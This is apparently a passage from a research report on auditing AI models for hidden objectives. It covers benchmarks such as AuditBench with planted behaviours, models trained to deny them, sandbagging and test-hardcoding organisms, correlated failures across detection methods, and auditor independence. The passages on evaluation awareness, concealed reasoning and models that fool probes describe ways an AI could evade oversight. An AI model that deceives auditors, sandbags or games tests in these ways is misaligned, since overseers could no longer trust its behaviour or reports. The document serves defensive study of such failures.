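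He thinks that no single method would be reliable enough, but that half a dozen good ones should detect any potentially catastrophic misalignment in systems with roughly the abilities of human experts. To escape them all, a model would have to plan harmful actions without showing any sign of it in its internal features or written reasoning, and tell real opportunities from the many artificial ones.

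How much assurance these requirements give together depends on whether a model could meet several of them in the same way. If it recognised tests reliably, it could behave well in all of them, and there might be little for the other methods to find. The results for Opus 4.6 suggest that models can recognise some tests without mentioning it, although recognising all of them would be much harder. The results also partly support Bowman, since the recognition left signs in the activations that another method could detect.

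The word "largely" matters a great deal, because with the miss rates used earlier, clean results from six independent methods would leave a probability of 0.05%, compared with 2.2% in the common-cause example.

Bowman recognises that failures could be correlated, and suggests asking researchers who know all the methods to build a misaligned model that gets past every one. If they succeed, the methods share a weakness that testing each one separately might have missed. If they fail, he considers this only indirect evidence of safety, because a model can be misaligned in many other ways. He also warns that retraining a model until it passes may select for one that can evade the tests, and that this risk grows with the number of attempts.

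Dung and Mai cite a 2025 argument by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, that interpretability is best seen as one of several layers of defence. On this view, interpretability is worth having if some of its errors differ from those of behavioural tests, but a clean result from it can't guarantee that a model is safe. One reason is that an SAE leaves part of a model's activations unexplained, and an objective could be there without appearing in any feature.

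Bowman and Nanda both want several layers and disagree mainly about how much assurance the layers provide together. Dung and Mai approach this question by asking which layers share weaknesses.

They compare seven techniques for making AI systems safe. Three train a model on feedback, one using feedback from people, one from another AI system, and one from a weaker supervisor. The other four are debate between AI systems, representation engineering (finding and changing concepts in a model's activations), iterated amplification (people break hard tasks into parts that weaker systems can do), and Scientist AI (a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals).

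For each technique, Dung and Mai consider seven conditions under which it might fail:

- developers are unwilling or unable to pay the cost of safety;
- capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps;
- models start pretending to be aligned early in training;
- AI systems collude with one another;
- narrow training causes misalignment in many other areas;
- judging a task is not much easier than doing it;
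- a model generalises from its alignment training in dangerous ways.

Dung and Mai use published research and their own reasoning to judge whether each technique is vulnerable to each condition. The three feedback methods, which are the easiest to add to current training, share five of the seven weaknesses. Of the seven techniques, only Scientist AI is not vulnerable to dangerous generalisation. Debate and representation engineering complement each other well, since dangerous generalisation is the only weakness they clearly share in the table. They conclude that relying only on the current feedback methods is risky, and recommend more research on combining debate with representation engineering.

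They describe their analysis as exploratory, and some of the judgements are debatable. For example, they mark iterated amplification in their table as prone to neither early deception nor collusion, but suggest in the text that it may be prone to both. They also leave out safety evaluations, so the results don't apply directly to audits. Representation engineering does resemble probing, though, in that both look for concepts in a model's activations.

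This kind of table can't give the probability that two methods fail together. Dung and Mai count a condition as a weakness if it creates a non-negligible chance of failure. That chance could be 5% or 100%, and the table doesn't show how likely the condition is to occur.

Suppose five audit methods each miss 40% of hidden objectives, and all are vulnerable to evaluation awareness, which occurs in 20% of cases where a hidden objective is present. If awareness makes every method miss, as in the common-cause example, five clean results leave a 2.2% probability of a hidden objective. If awareness only raises each method's miss rate from 37.5% to 50%, and the misses are otherwise independent, the probability is 0.14%, close to the 0.11% for fully independent methods. The table entries would be the same in both cases.

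The likelihood of shared weaknesses matters more than their number, so counting them doesn't solve this problem. Methods with no listed weakness in common can still fail together because of a condition nobody thought to list, or because some objectives are harder to find, as happened with the separately written missile programs.

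## What experiments with planted behaviours show about overlap

A list of shared parts shows which methods could fail together, but measuring how often they do takes an experiment. Researchers can plant a known behaviour in each of many models, run every method on every model, and count the models in which all the methods miss the behaviour.

### Estimating joint misses from repeated runs

An audit may find a behaviour on one run and miss it on the next, so researchers audit each model several times with each method. Let m₁ᵢ be the share of runs in which the first method misses the behaviour in model i, and m₂ᵢ the same share for the second method. With N models,

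J ≈ (1/N) Σ m₁ᵢ · m₂ᵢ

A method's miss rate on one model estimates the difficulty function at one point. Multiplying the two methods' miss rates to estimate how often both miss assumes that they miss independently on each model. This is reasonable if the runs are separate, because a shared weakness, such as a prompt that never triggers the behaviour, already shows up as a high miss rate for both methods.

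We have to multiply the methods' miss rates for each model before averaging over all the models. If we average each method's miss rate first and then multiply, we get the figure for independent methods. The two results differ by the covariance in Littlewood and Miller's formula.

The precision of the estimate depends much more on the number of different behaviours than on the number of runs on each. If a set of methods found every one of 14 planted behaviours, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that J is below about 19% for behaviours of that kind. If the probability of a hidden objective was 10% before testing, clean results from the whole set could still leave it as high as 2.1%.

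### AuditBench

AuditBench comes fairly close to this design. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in nearly every response, while others appear only in certain contexts. For example, a model with "Contextual Optimism" gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else.

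The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. In transcript distillation, the model learns from 6,000 conversations per behaviour. In half of them, another model displays the behaviour because its system prompt tells it to, and the rest are ordinary conversations. In synthetic document fine-tuning, the model learns from 40,000 invented documents that describe the behaviour as a known fact about a fictional AI model called PRISM-4. The model being trained then plays the role of PRISM-4.

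They also trained the models not to confess in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates conversations filtered to remove any admission. In KTO, the model learns from pairs of responses, with the confession as the bad example and the denial as the good one. Before this training, the synthetic-document models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the transcript models on about 9%. After KTO, the rates were about 2% and 1%.

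Fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training against confession make 56 models. An investigator agent audited each model 16 times with each of 13 tool configurations, for a total of 11,648 runs. One configuration had only ordinary chat, and each of the others added one tool:

- prefilling, which fixes the first words of the model's answer;
- user sampling, which has the model write the user's message instead of its own;
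- text completion, which has the model continue raw text outside any conversation;
- scaffolded versions of those three, in which a helper model writes many inputs and the agent receives all the results;
- transcripts from Petri, a program that tests the model in a range of scripted scenarios;
- steering, which adds a direction to the model's activations, with one version meant to increase honesty and one to imitate prefilling;
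- a sparse autoencoder;
- the logit lens, which reads an intermediate layer as if it were the last one;
- an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with plain chat and 58.0% with the best tool, scaffolded text completion, but these are averages over very different types of model. Averaged across tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on synthetic-document models with SFT and 22.2% on transcript models with KTO. On this hardest type, nine of the twelve tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

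Tools that work in quite different ways had trouble with the same models, as we would expect if difficulty is partly a property of the model. If a test set contained only the easiest and hardest types of model, in equal numbers, a tool with the average miss rate on each type would miss 63% overall. Five independent audits with that miss rate would all miss 10% of the time, but five audits whose miss rates vary with model type in this way would all miss 16% of the time. Differences between the 14 behaviours could increase this overlap, or reduce it if tools with equally low scores on the hardest models find different behaviours there.

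The newer methods in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* compare AuditBench models with a reference model to bring out words that the planted behaviour makes more likely but that rarely appear in normal output. One version did substantially better than earlier methods on synthetic-document models but stayed near the baseline on transcript models. An auditor whose other tools already struggle with transcript models would gain less from adding it than its average score suggests.

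### Tools that cover for each other

But in some AuditBench results, other methods found a behaviour that plain chat usually missed. Models with the "Anti AI Regulation" behaviour express scepticism about regulating AI when a conversation turns to specific legislation. On the synthetic-document model with SFT, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat, 8 with the sparse autoencoder (SAE), 14 with the activation oracle, and 15 each with scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion. The SAE listed features for AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias appeared.

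The agent rarely found Contextual Optimism through plain chat, and none of the white-box tools helped. With scaffolded user sampling, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the synthetic-document model with SFT and in 14 of 16 on the corresponding transcript model. When the target model had to write the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then told the target that it was talking to people from different AI laboratories and saw the favouritism.

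The shared prompts probably explain much of this. The logit lens and activation oracle tools read activations from the same 50 generic prompts as the SAE tool. If none of those prompts presents the user as an Anthropic researcher, the activations may contain nothing for any of the three tools to detect. The benchmark counts them as separate tools, but their failures here are not independent because they share the same prompts. User sampling avoids the problem because the target supplies the missing context.

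As a rough calculation, suppose that a hidden objective is equally likely to resemble either behaviour, and that plain chat, the SAE and the oracle always miss Contextual Optimism (a slight exaggeration for plain chat). All three together miss Anti AI Regulation about 6% of the time, so their joint miss rate averaged over both behaviours is 53%. If the probability of a hidden objective was 10% beforehand, three clean results would lower it only to 5.6%. With scaffolded user sampling added, the joint miss rate would fall to about 6%, and four clean results would lower the probability to 0.7%.

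### A joint miss rate for two behaviours

Sheshadri and his co-authors chose those two cases to show tools making a difference. Compared with plain chat, Petri transcripts helped the agent find one behaviour but made it miss another more often. Models with the "Defer-To-Users" behaviour agree with users who are wrong, while models with the "Animal Welfare" behaviour withhold information that someone might use to harm animals. Each configuration had 64 runs per behaviour, across four models. The agent found Defer-To-Users in 17 runs with plain chat and 41 with Petri transcripts. It found Animal Welfare in 60 runs with plain chat and 37 with Petri transcripts.

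| Miss rate | Defer-To-Users | Animal Welfare | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | 0.734 | 0.063 | 0.398 |
| Chat with Petri transcripts | 0.359 | 0.422 | 0.391 |
| One audit of each kind, both miss | 0.264 | 0.026 | 0.145 |
| Two plain-chat audits, both miss | 0.54 | 0.004 | 0.27 |
| Two Petri audits, both miss | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

The last three rows assume that misses are independent within each behaviour. Combining the two audits gives a joint miss rate of 0.145, slightly below the 0.156 that independence would predict from their average miss rates. Clean results from both would lower the probability of a hidden objective from 10% to 1.6%. Mixing the two kinds of audit is much better than running plain chat twice, but hardly better than running the Petri version twice.

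Even for these two behaviours, 0.145 is uncertain because each row pools four models that differ in how hard they are to audit. The joint miss rate could be as high as 0.21 if plain chat and Petri tended to miss the same models, or as low as 0.05 if they tended to miss different ones. That range is much wider than the gap between 0.145 and 0.156, so the gap is not good evidence that the misses are negatively correlated.

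Two behaviours out of 14 can't support a general conclusion. A fuller estimate is possible from each tool's success rates on each of the 56 models, by multiplying the two tools' miss rates for each model and then averaging the products. This estimate would include the effect of the training method, which the calculation above leaves out, and the poor results on transcript models trained with KTO would raise it.

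Researchers can also directly count the planted behaviours that every auditor misses, without assuming that auditors fail independently. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), 13 of 33 planted acts of sabotage were not fully identified in any report from a human or AI auditor.

### Evidence that the agent does not use

Sheshadri's team also tested the AuditBench tools without the agent. They ran each tool on a fixed set of inputs, told Claude Sonnet 4.5 what the planted behaviour was, and asked it whether each output was strong evidence for that behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the agent's results. The team calls this mismatch the tool-to-agent gap.

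One reason is that agents underuse good tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it. Scaffolded text completion reliably brought out certain behaviours in synthetic-document models, but agents with the plain version found those behaviours in only about 15% of runs. The scaffolding mostly does what the agent could have done by calling the tool more often with better inputs.

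A tool can also make an agent miss behaviours it would otherwise have found. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with only chat. Half of the agents with Petri used those questions to pursue ideas from its summaries, such as self-preservation, that agents without it almost never raised. This may be why the agent found Animal Welfare in 60 runs without Petri but 37 with it. Models under honesty steering often claimed faults they didn't have, and agents then followed these false leads. On synthetic-document models with SFT, agents with Petri scored 5 percentage points below those with plain chat, and agents with honesty steering scored 11 points below.

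Even an agent that has the evidence may not recognise it. One model with a planted behaviour hardcodes the answers to impossible programming problems so that its code passes the tests. The SAE listed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but agents kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Another model becomes more and more peppy during a conversation. Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy.

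This matters for overlap because the same agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the output of every tool. Suppose that two tools independently produce good evidence for 80% of hidden objectives, but that the agent fails to recognise 25% of objectives whichever tool supplies the evidence. Each tool then has a miss rate of 40%, as in the worked example, and the two together miss 28%. Adding more tools could not bring the joint miss rate below 25%, although a better agent might. If each tool's 40% miss rate were instead due entirely to outputs that contained no evidence, changing the agent would not reduce it.

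For each planted behaviour, an auditor should therefore record whether the tool's output contained the evidence and whether the agent reached the right conclusion. The auditor should use the agent's rate of correct conclusions in Bayes' theorem, because a clean result is the agent's conclusion. The rate at which the tool's output contained the evidence helps the auditor decide what to replace.

The joint miss rate of 0.145 is for two separate audits by agents that don't see each other's work. It may not hold for one agent with both tools, which can miss behaviours that one of the separate audits would find. For example, every AuditBench configuration includes ordinary chat, but the agent found Animal Welfare less often when Petri was added, so adding Petri must have done more than add information.

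White-box tools looked better in an earlier experiment. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how an investigator agent, given chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools, uncovered a model's planted goal. In one example, the agent used interpretability to form a suspicion that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it by questioning the model. That experiment involved only one planted goal, and across AuditBench's 56 models the best results came from scaffolded black-box tools.

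### What a second method adds to the first

A white-box tool can get credit for something that prompting would have revealed anyway. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder in *Pando*, and designed an experiment to remove it. They trained 720 copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, to make yes-or-no decisions from ten fields, for example whether to buy a car given its colour, horsepower and other details. Each copy followed its own hidden rule, a decision tree that used one to four of the fields.

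Some copies learned to give the true rule as their reason, some to give no reason, and some to give a confident but false reason that cited fields the rule didn't use. An agent then saw ten inputs with a model's decisions and tried to predict the model's decisions on other inputs. The agent could also have the output of one tool, computed on the same ten inputs. GPT-5.1 worked out a rule from this evidence and GPT-4.1 applied it, with the same instructions for every tool.

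When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them for the reason worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they gave no reason or a false one, gradient-based methods, which estimate how much each field affects the decision, improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. An automated search of 78 further experiments found only modest improvements on the gradient methods.

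Zhong and colleagues suggest why some internal readings helped and others didn't. The gradient scores depended mainly on which fields drove the decision. Most of the other readings depended mainly on which field the model was processing and what value it had, both of which were already in the input. If that is right, an auditor who found nothing with the logit lens, an SAE and a circuit tracer might have three clean results from methods that all reflected what the model was reading instead of how it decided.

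They also derive a limit on how much a second source can add. Let D be the examples the agent has seen, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's decision on it. Then the best achievable gain in accuracy from adding W satisfies

0 ≤ gain ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Here I(Y; W | D, V, X) is the information that W carries about Y beyond what D, V and X already provide. If W adds no information, the gain is zero, however accurate the tool is by itself. If W adds 0.02 nats of information (a fair coin toss carries about 0.69), the gain is at most 10 percentage points. Similarly, a second clean result adds assurance only if it provides information that the first did not.

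Pando tests prediction rather than detection. The agent is told that a rule exists and what form the inputs take, which makes its task much easier than searching for an unknown objective. The reported gains are averages for each tool separately, so they don't show whether two tools failed on the same models.

### When the model writes its bias down

*How to train your model organism*, an October 2026 study, gives some evidence about which models are easy for several methods at once. Researchers planted three biases in medical models based on Llama 3.1 8B. The models became more likely to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, to choose aggressive treatment for young patients, or to choose low doses for Asian patients. The models learned only which answer to give, so any reasoning they wrote came from the original model's habits.

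An agent audited 163 of these models, three times each, and a judge scored its description of the bias from 1 to 5. The agent started with ten of the model's own answers in which the bias was present. Unlike the AuditBench agents, it didn't have to find a prompt that triggered the behaviour, so any misses must come from how it read the evidence or from how little evidence the answers contained.

The most useful predictor of a black-box audit's success was how often the model explicitly used the bias in its written reasoning when it chose the biased answer (correlation of +0.79). A null result from such an audit is therefore much less informative about a model whose written reasoning leaves the bias out.

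The effect of the white-box tools depended on the bias. All three (honesty steering, an SAE and the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words) helped with race bias, but honesty steering reduced the recovery score for age bias by 0.21. Race bias was also the easiest to find overall and age bias the hardest, so in this experiment the extra tools helped where the auditor already did best.

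Some overlap could come from the models themselves. Among race-bias models, those that kept more of their medical accuracy tended to mention the bias more often in their reasoning (a correlation of +0.34) and to show it more in the Jacobian lens (+0.49). The bias would then tend to be easier to detect in the same models with either method. This would be a weak source of dependence, because if retained accuracy were the only link between the two measurements, these figures would imply a correlation between them of only about 0.17.

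The study also raises a doubt about Pando's results. The Pando models it examined had lost some of their ability to hold an ordinary conversation, and their written reasoning was easy to distinguish from the original model's. When the researchers retrained 80 of these models by another method, with the same hidden rules, the logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities improved most. Changes in the quality measures accounted for an extra 25% of the variation in the logit lens's results. In a separate set of 19 models with harmless quirks, the logit lens also did better on models that scored higher on a general knowledge test (correlation +0.76).

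Training damage to the organisms could therefore explain some of the shared failures in these experiments. The evidence is correlational, as the study acknowledges, and for gender bias the relationship with chat quality was reversed. An auditor estimating J should include organisms from several training methods, then check whether the estimate changes much after leaving out one method.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

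All of these experiments use behaviours deliberately trained into a model. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, studied odd behaviour that nobody had planted. Their program samples 30 responses to each of many prompts, flags something unexpected, and edits the prompt to find the cause.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B was asked to explain code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). It gave the wrong range for the function's output in 26 of 30 responses. When the parameters were renamed a and b, it made this error in only 1 of 30. The original names apparently misled the model.

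The researchers turned such experiments into questions for another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Opus read the original conversation and judged whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer was yes for edits that had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no for edits that had changed it by at most 15. Opus worked either from the conversation alone or with up to five calls to one tool: an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) or an SAE.

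None of the tools improved on reading the conversation for either target model. Replacing Opus with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't change this result, and neither did an overnight automated search for better prompts and settings. The tools affected Opus's answers, but they misled it about as often as they helped. Their outputs usually included both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour it caused, but didn't connect them. The NLA's output explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the claims whose edits changed the behaviour.

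Karvonen and colleagues think planted behaviours are easier to investigate with these tools because narrow fine-tuning leaves concepts in the model's activations that don't fit the context. For example, a model's secret word may show up in its activations even though it appears nowhere in the conversation, so an auditor can look for concepts that don't belong. The randomNum case had no such concept because the cause was an ordinary feature of the prompt, and the auditor had to work out its effect.

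They also re-examined four published cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause of a behaviour, including the answers in Russian and the rigged calculator described earlier. Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone, though the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers, which may have helped Opus a little. Still, a tool adds less to an audit than its successes suggest if a capable model would have guessed the same causes without it.

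One limit of the experiment is that Opus already knew which behaviour to explain, whereas an auditor looking for a hidden objective doesn't. A real hidden objective might also resemble a secret word more than a confusion over parameter names, in which case the tools could do better than they did here. The results also don't cover steering, because the researchers barred the tools from changing the prompt or the activations.

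### Using the estimates in a real audit

A joint miss rate measured on planted behaviours may differ from the rate in a real audit. Narrow fine-tuning probably makes individual miss rates too low, especially for white-box tools. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be easier to audit than models whose faults develop more diffusely during training. Narrow fine-tuning could also make methods look more complementary than they are. If the activation oracle catches planted behaviours that chat misses because it detects unusual traces of the fine-tuning, it may lose that advantage on models without such traces.

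The organisms can have accidental faults too. In the first version of AuditBench, 11.2% of the KTO training pairs mistakenly used a user's message as the good response. As a result, some models wrote the user's next message after finishing their own. The researchers found this in 20.3% of the audit transcripts they scanned, almost always with KTO models. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. Such a fault affects every method that uses the model, so it can create or hide overlap. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a separate behavioural check, planned in advance, of 13 AuditBench models. Its researchers kept only seven as a clean set for their own tests.

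Scoring in AuditBench also differs from real use. Two audits together get twenty guesses at the behaviour, but an organisation that received twenty guesses about a real model would still have to decide which to believe. The runs also include no negative controls, and the agent cannot report that it found nothing, so they don't measure the false-alarm rate for clean models.

The hardest problem is that researchers can plant only behaviours they have thought of. The people who choose these behaviours usually know the tools, and may think of the same kinds of fault as the people who design the tests. Every method might lack the right prompt, label or hypothesis for a kind of objective that nobody imagined. The overlap measured on known behaviours would then understate how often the methods fail together. Researchers can partly check for this by choosing their set of tools using some behaviours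 and measuring its joint miss rate on others, preferably ones planted by people who don't know which tools are in the set, but this doesn't cover faults that neither group would think of.

These estimates are still useful because an auditor who combines several clean results has to assume something about J. Multiplying the miss rates assumes the methods fail independently, which the results on transcript models with KTO give reason to doubt. Using only the smallest miss rate assumes the other methods add nothing, which the user-sampling result contradicts for at least one behaviour.

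Poor results also carry over to real audits better than good ones do. Zhong and colleagues argue that methods which struggle in their simple setting are unlikely to solve the harder problem. Similarly, if all the tools in a set miss the same 40% of planted behaviours, an auditor has little reason to expect the set to do better on real ones.

The auditor can also include doubt about unfamiliar objectives in the calculation. Suppose J, the joint miss rate, is 0.145 for objectives that resemble planted behaviours, as in the example with plain chat and Petri, but there is a 20% chance that a real objective is of a kind both audits always miss. J then rises to 0.316, and the probability of a hidden objective after two clean results rises from 1.6% to 3.4%. More runs on the same planted behaviours would do little to reduce J, because 0.2 of it comes from the auditor's guess about unfamiliar objectives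 and only 0.116 from the experiments.

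## What makes audit teams independent

A developer can ask another team to examine a model in case its own staff have all overlooked the same kind of fault. The second team's clean result adds the most assurance when the two teams rarely miss the same faults, and hiring outsiders doesn't guarantee that. Teams can differ in who pays and controls them, which tools and language models they use, what evidence they examine, and what they suspect.

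The Bird Labs model, which steers enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and denies doing so, can illustrate all four kinds of independence. Suppose the developer's first auditor ran a lie-detecting probe on conversations under the free-customer prompt and found nothing. Four more auditors then test the model, each independent of the first in a different way.

- A regulator pays an outside firm, which has no reason to please the developer. The firm runs the developer's probe on the developer's transcripts to look for lies, and finds nothing.
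- A colleague of the first auditor builds a new probe and has another company's language model read the transcripts. They are the same transcripts, so this finds nothing either.
- An employee collects new conversations with enterprise customers and runs the old probe on them. Customers rarely ask a model whether it has a hidden goal, so there may be no false denials to detect.
- Another employee starts with the same manager, probe and transcripts but suspects that the model treats some customers differently. She asks about its goals under both prompts, and the probe detects most of the false denials under the enterprise prompt.

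The only auditor who finds the objective works for the developer and uses its tools. But her manager could still suppress her report, and then independence from the developer's pay and control would matter most. If the developer had supplied the wrong version of the model by mistake, every auditor who relied on that copy would fail to find the objective, whatever they suspected.

### The weakest link

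Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit from 0 to 3 on three of these kinds of independence.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What its AI tools share with the audited system | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | Same model, prompts and tools | The audited system itself |
| 1 | A second team with the same reporting line | Different model version, but some shared tools or hosting | The operator or provider, but not the system |
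| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party pays | Different model family, vendor and tools | Nobody after signing, though the provider could fabricate a record beforehand |
| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No shared learned component, or a fixed check that anyone can rerun | Only someone who compromises the secure hardware that produced it |

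The overall grade is the lowest of the three. A regulator's auditor who runs the audited company's model on the system's own account of itself therefore gets grade 0. The argument for this rule is that defeating one safeguard is enough to get an undeserved clean report. An auditor under the company's control could sign one knowingly, and an honest auditor could be misled by falsified records. If a company won't disclose which components its system uses, the second grade can't be higher than 1.

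The evidence grade doesn't measure how much the evidence covers. A log with a valid signature may still omit half of a conversation. One company that applied the scheme to its own records of 3,413 public addresses had to exclude 82 because it might have read only part of the response. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to state separately whether each observation was complete, what population it came from, and what they left out. In the Bird Labs case, even a perfectly secure log of free-customer conversations would contain no evidence about enterprise customers.

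Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how well different arrangements would work by multiplying the chance that an auditor finds a fault the audited system missed by the chance that the auditor reports it once found. The result is zero if the records couldn't contain the fault. It is 8.9% (9.9% × 0.9) for an outside firm that uses the audited system's model family, and 51.6% (85.9% × 0.6) for an in-house team with very different tools.

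All of these figures rest on assumptions, not measurements. The authors chose the reporting probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and assumed that common causes account for 90% of misses with a shared model family and 5% with very different tools. Under a less favourable assumption about the tools, the in-house figure falls to 30.6%. The in-house team still does better, but only because the authors assumed that shared tools cause far more failures than a shared employer does.

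Even within this model, the overall grade can mislead. The in-house audit gets grade 1, below the proposed minimum of 2 for high-risk systems. Yet its worst result across four kinds of fault is 51.6%, better than the 45.8% for an audit with grade 2 on all three scales. Another grade 1 audit never finds two of the four kinds, because the provider can rewrite its logs. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore ask auditors to publish all three grades.

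The scheme has no grade for hypotheses. The authors acknowledge that a high grade on a badly designed audit gives only "well-attested irrelevance". This gap matters for hidden objectives, because a team can miss one without anyone interfering. Suppose shared tools, shared evidence and shared suspicions each independently cause two teams to miss the same objective, with probabilities of 10%, 10% and 20% respectively. The chance that both teams miss it is then at least 35%. Giving one team different tools would lower that minimum to 28%, while giving it different suspicions would lower it to 19%. None of the three grades would reflect the improvement from different suspicions.

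### Transluce at OpenAI

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (13 November 2026) describes an arrangement that is more independent in some respects than in others. Staff from Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, are to work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December. They will assess the company's internal alignment evaluations, including how well these capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended).

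The staff may use a handful of models, including at least one OpenAI has not released, and read the models' raw written reasoning. They may also read selected evaluations, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. Outside evaluators have generally not had this kind of information, though Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

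OpenAI doesn't pay Transluce or its staff, which gives them one less reason to want a favourable result. But OpenAI must approve the people who take part, and it decides whether to grant requests for more access. This arrangement is probably no better than grade 2 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's first scale, because no third party appointed Transluce or can enforce its access. Transluce can appeal to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

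Transluce and OpenAI share more of the inputs. Transluce can use some of its own tools and evaluations, but OpenAI provides the computers and infrastructure. OpenAI also chose the prompts that produced the past transcripts, so the transcripts will not show any behaviour that those prompts never brought out. New tests on the available models could help find such behaviour. But Transluce's main task is to examine OpenAI's evaluations, and an assessor who starts from someone else's list of tests may find it harder to think of what the list omits.

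Transluce has editorial control of its public report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about unreleased models, so the absence of a finding about one in the public report isn't a clean result. The board's committee will receive the full findings. Transluce also plans to list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused, which will help readers see what a clean result doesn't cover.

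If Transluce concludes that the evaluations are good at detecting deception, that is evidence that their miss rate is low, which makes OpenAI's existing clean results more informative. The report shouldn't also count as a separate clean examination of the model, because that would use the same transcripts twice.

### Second opinions from other language models

Many audit teams use language models to read transcripts, and might switch to another company's model to get a fresh opinion. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether this works on a simpler task. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of statements, deciding whether the first statement implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

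The nine models were wrong 32% of the time on average. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong together on less than one of the 1,000 pairs, but this happened on 51. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. How often all nine failed together matters more to an auditor, and by that measure they were worth about 2.6 independent models.

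The cause of the overlap is less clear. Kohli grouped the pairs by how much the human annotators disagreed, as a measure of difficulty. Independent judges would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote, while the real panel reached 72%. Difficulty explained only 6.8% of that gap, or 13.5% with finer groups.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) reached a very different conclusion by estimating question difficulty from the models' own results. It used two sets of questions, one answered by 72 models and the other by 451. Once the analysis allowed some questions to be harder than others, the apparent correlation between models became much weaker or reversed. Zinner (2026) describes a similar pattern in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, a small report without peer review. The median agreement between models was 0.498 before adjusting for difficulty, and the median correlation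 afterwards was −0.018. A little dependence remained in a new test of ten models.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measure difficulty differently. Suppose every model gets a question wrong because of a misconception that no person shares. People find the question easy, so Kohli's method would count the models' errors as unexplained overlap. Most models got it wrong, so the other two methods would classify it as hard, and their adjusted figures would exclude the overlap. An auditor who wants the joint miss rate has to count these errors however difficulty is measured, because the models are all still wrong.

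Some evidence also suggests that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models to make rough numerical estimates. When one model answered the same question repeatedly, its answers scattered independently around its own average. But different models tended to err in the same direction on the same question, with a correlation of about 0.65 between their average errors. Difficulty alone would produce large errors, with no particular reason for them all to go the same way. Mistakes in the answer key were not the main cause of the shared direction, which could come from similar training text or from how the questions were written.

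Using models from a different supplier may not make audit teams much more independent. In the same study, models from one family were not distinguishably more alike in their errors than models from different families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and that the shared errors had no simple explanation in model family, prompt style or training seed. On one dataset, judges from the same family had more strongly correlated errors, but the ten judges were still equivalent to only 3.36 independent ones.

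People might be a better second opinion. By Kohli's measure, human annotators were worth 5.8 votes on the same statements, compared with 2.18 for the models. That comparison favours people, because the majority of annotators defined the right answer, so most of them could never be wrong together. All of these tasks were also much simpler than an audit, so the effective numbers shouldn't be applied to audits. They are still a reason to measure overlap before treating two suppliers' models as separate opinions.

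### What human teams miss

In the 2025 auditing game mentioned earlier, three of four human teams found a planted objective. A 25% miss rate for human teams would be a reasonable estimate only if the four teams had comparable access. If a team fails because it can't examine something that the others can, its failure is evidence about the value of that access, but it is little evidence about whether a second team with the same limited access would have found anything new.

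In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) kept the same auditors but changed their access. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. The auditors, a separate team of three or four people, had to identify those two without knowing how the first team had made any of the models. In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use deception probes.

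The team classified one of the five models correctly. They were over 90% confident that each of the three harmless models was sandbagging. The only model they recommended for deployment was one of the two sandbaggers, so in this tiny sample their approval was evidence that a model was sandbagging.

The team then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct example revealed the abilities of the sandbagger the team had previously approved, and the team raised its probability that this model was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. But it lowered its probability for the other sandbagger from 93% to 49%, and so missed a model it had caught before. The team classified two of the five models correctly. Later analysis suggested that the same kind of training would probably have exposed the other sandbagger too, but the team hadn't had time to try it on the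 relevant test.

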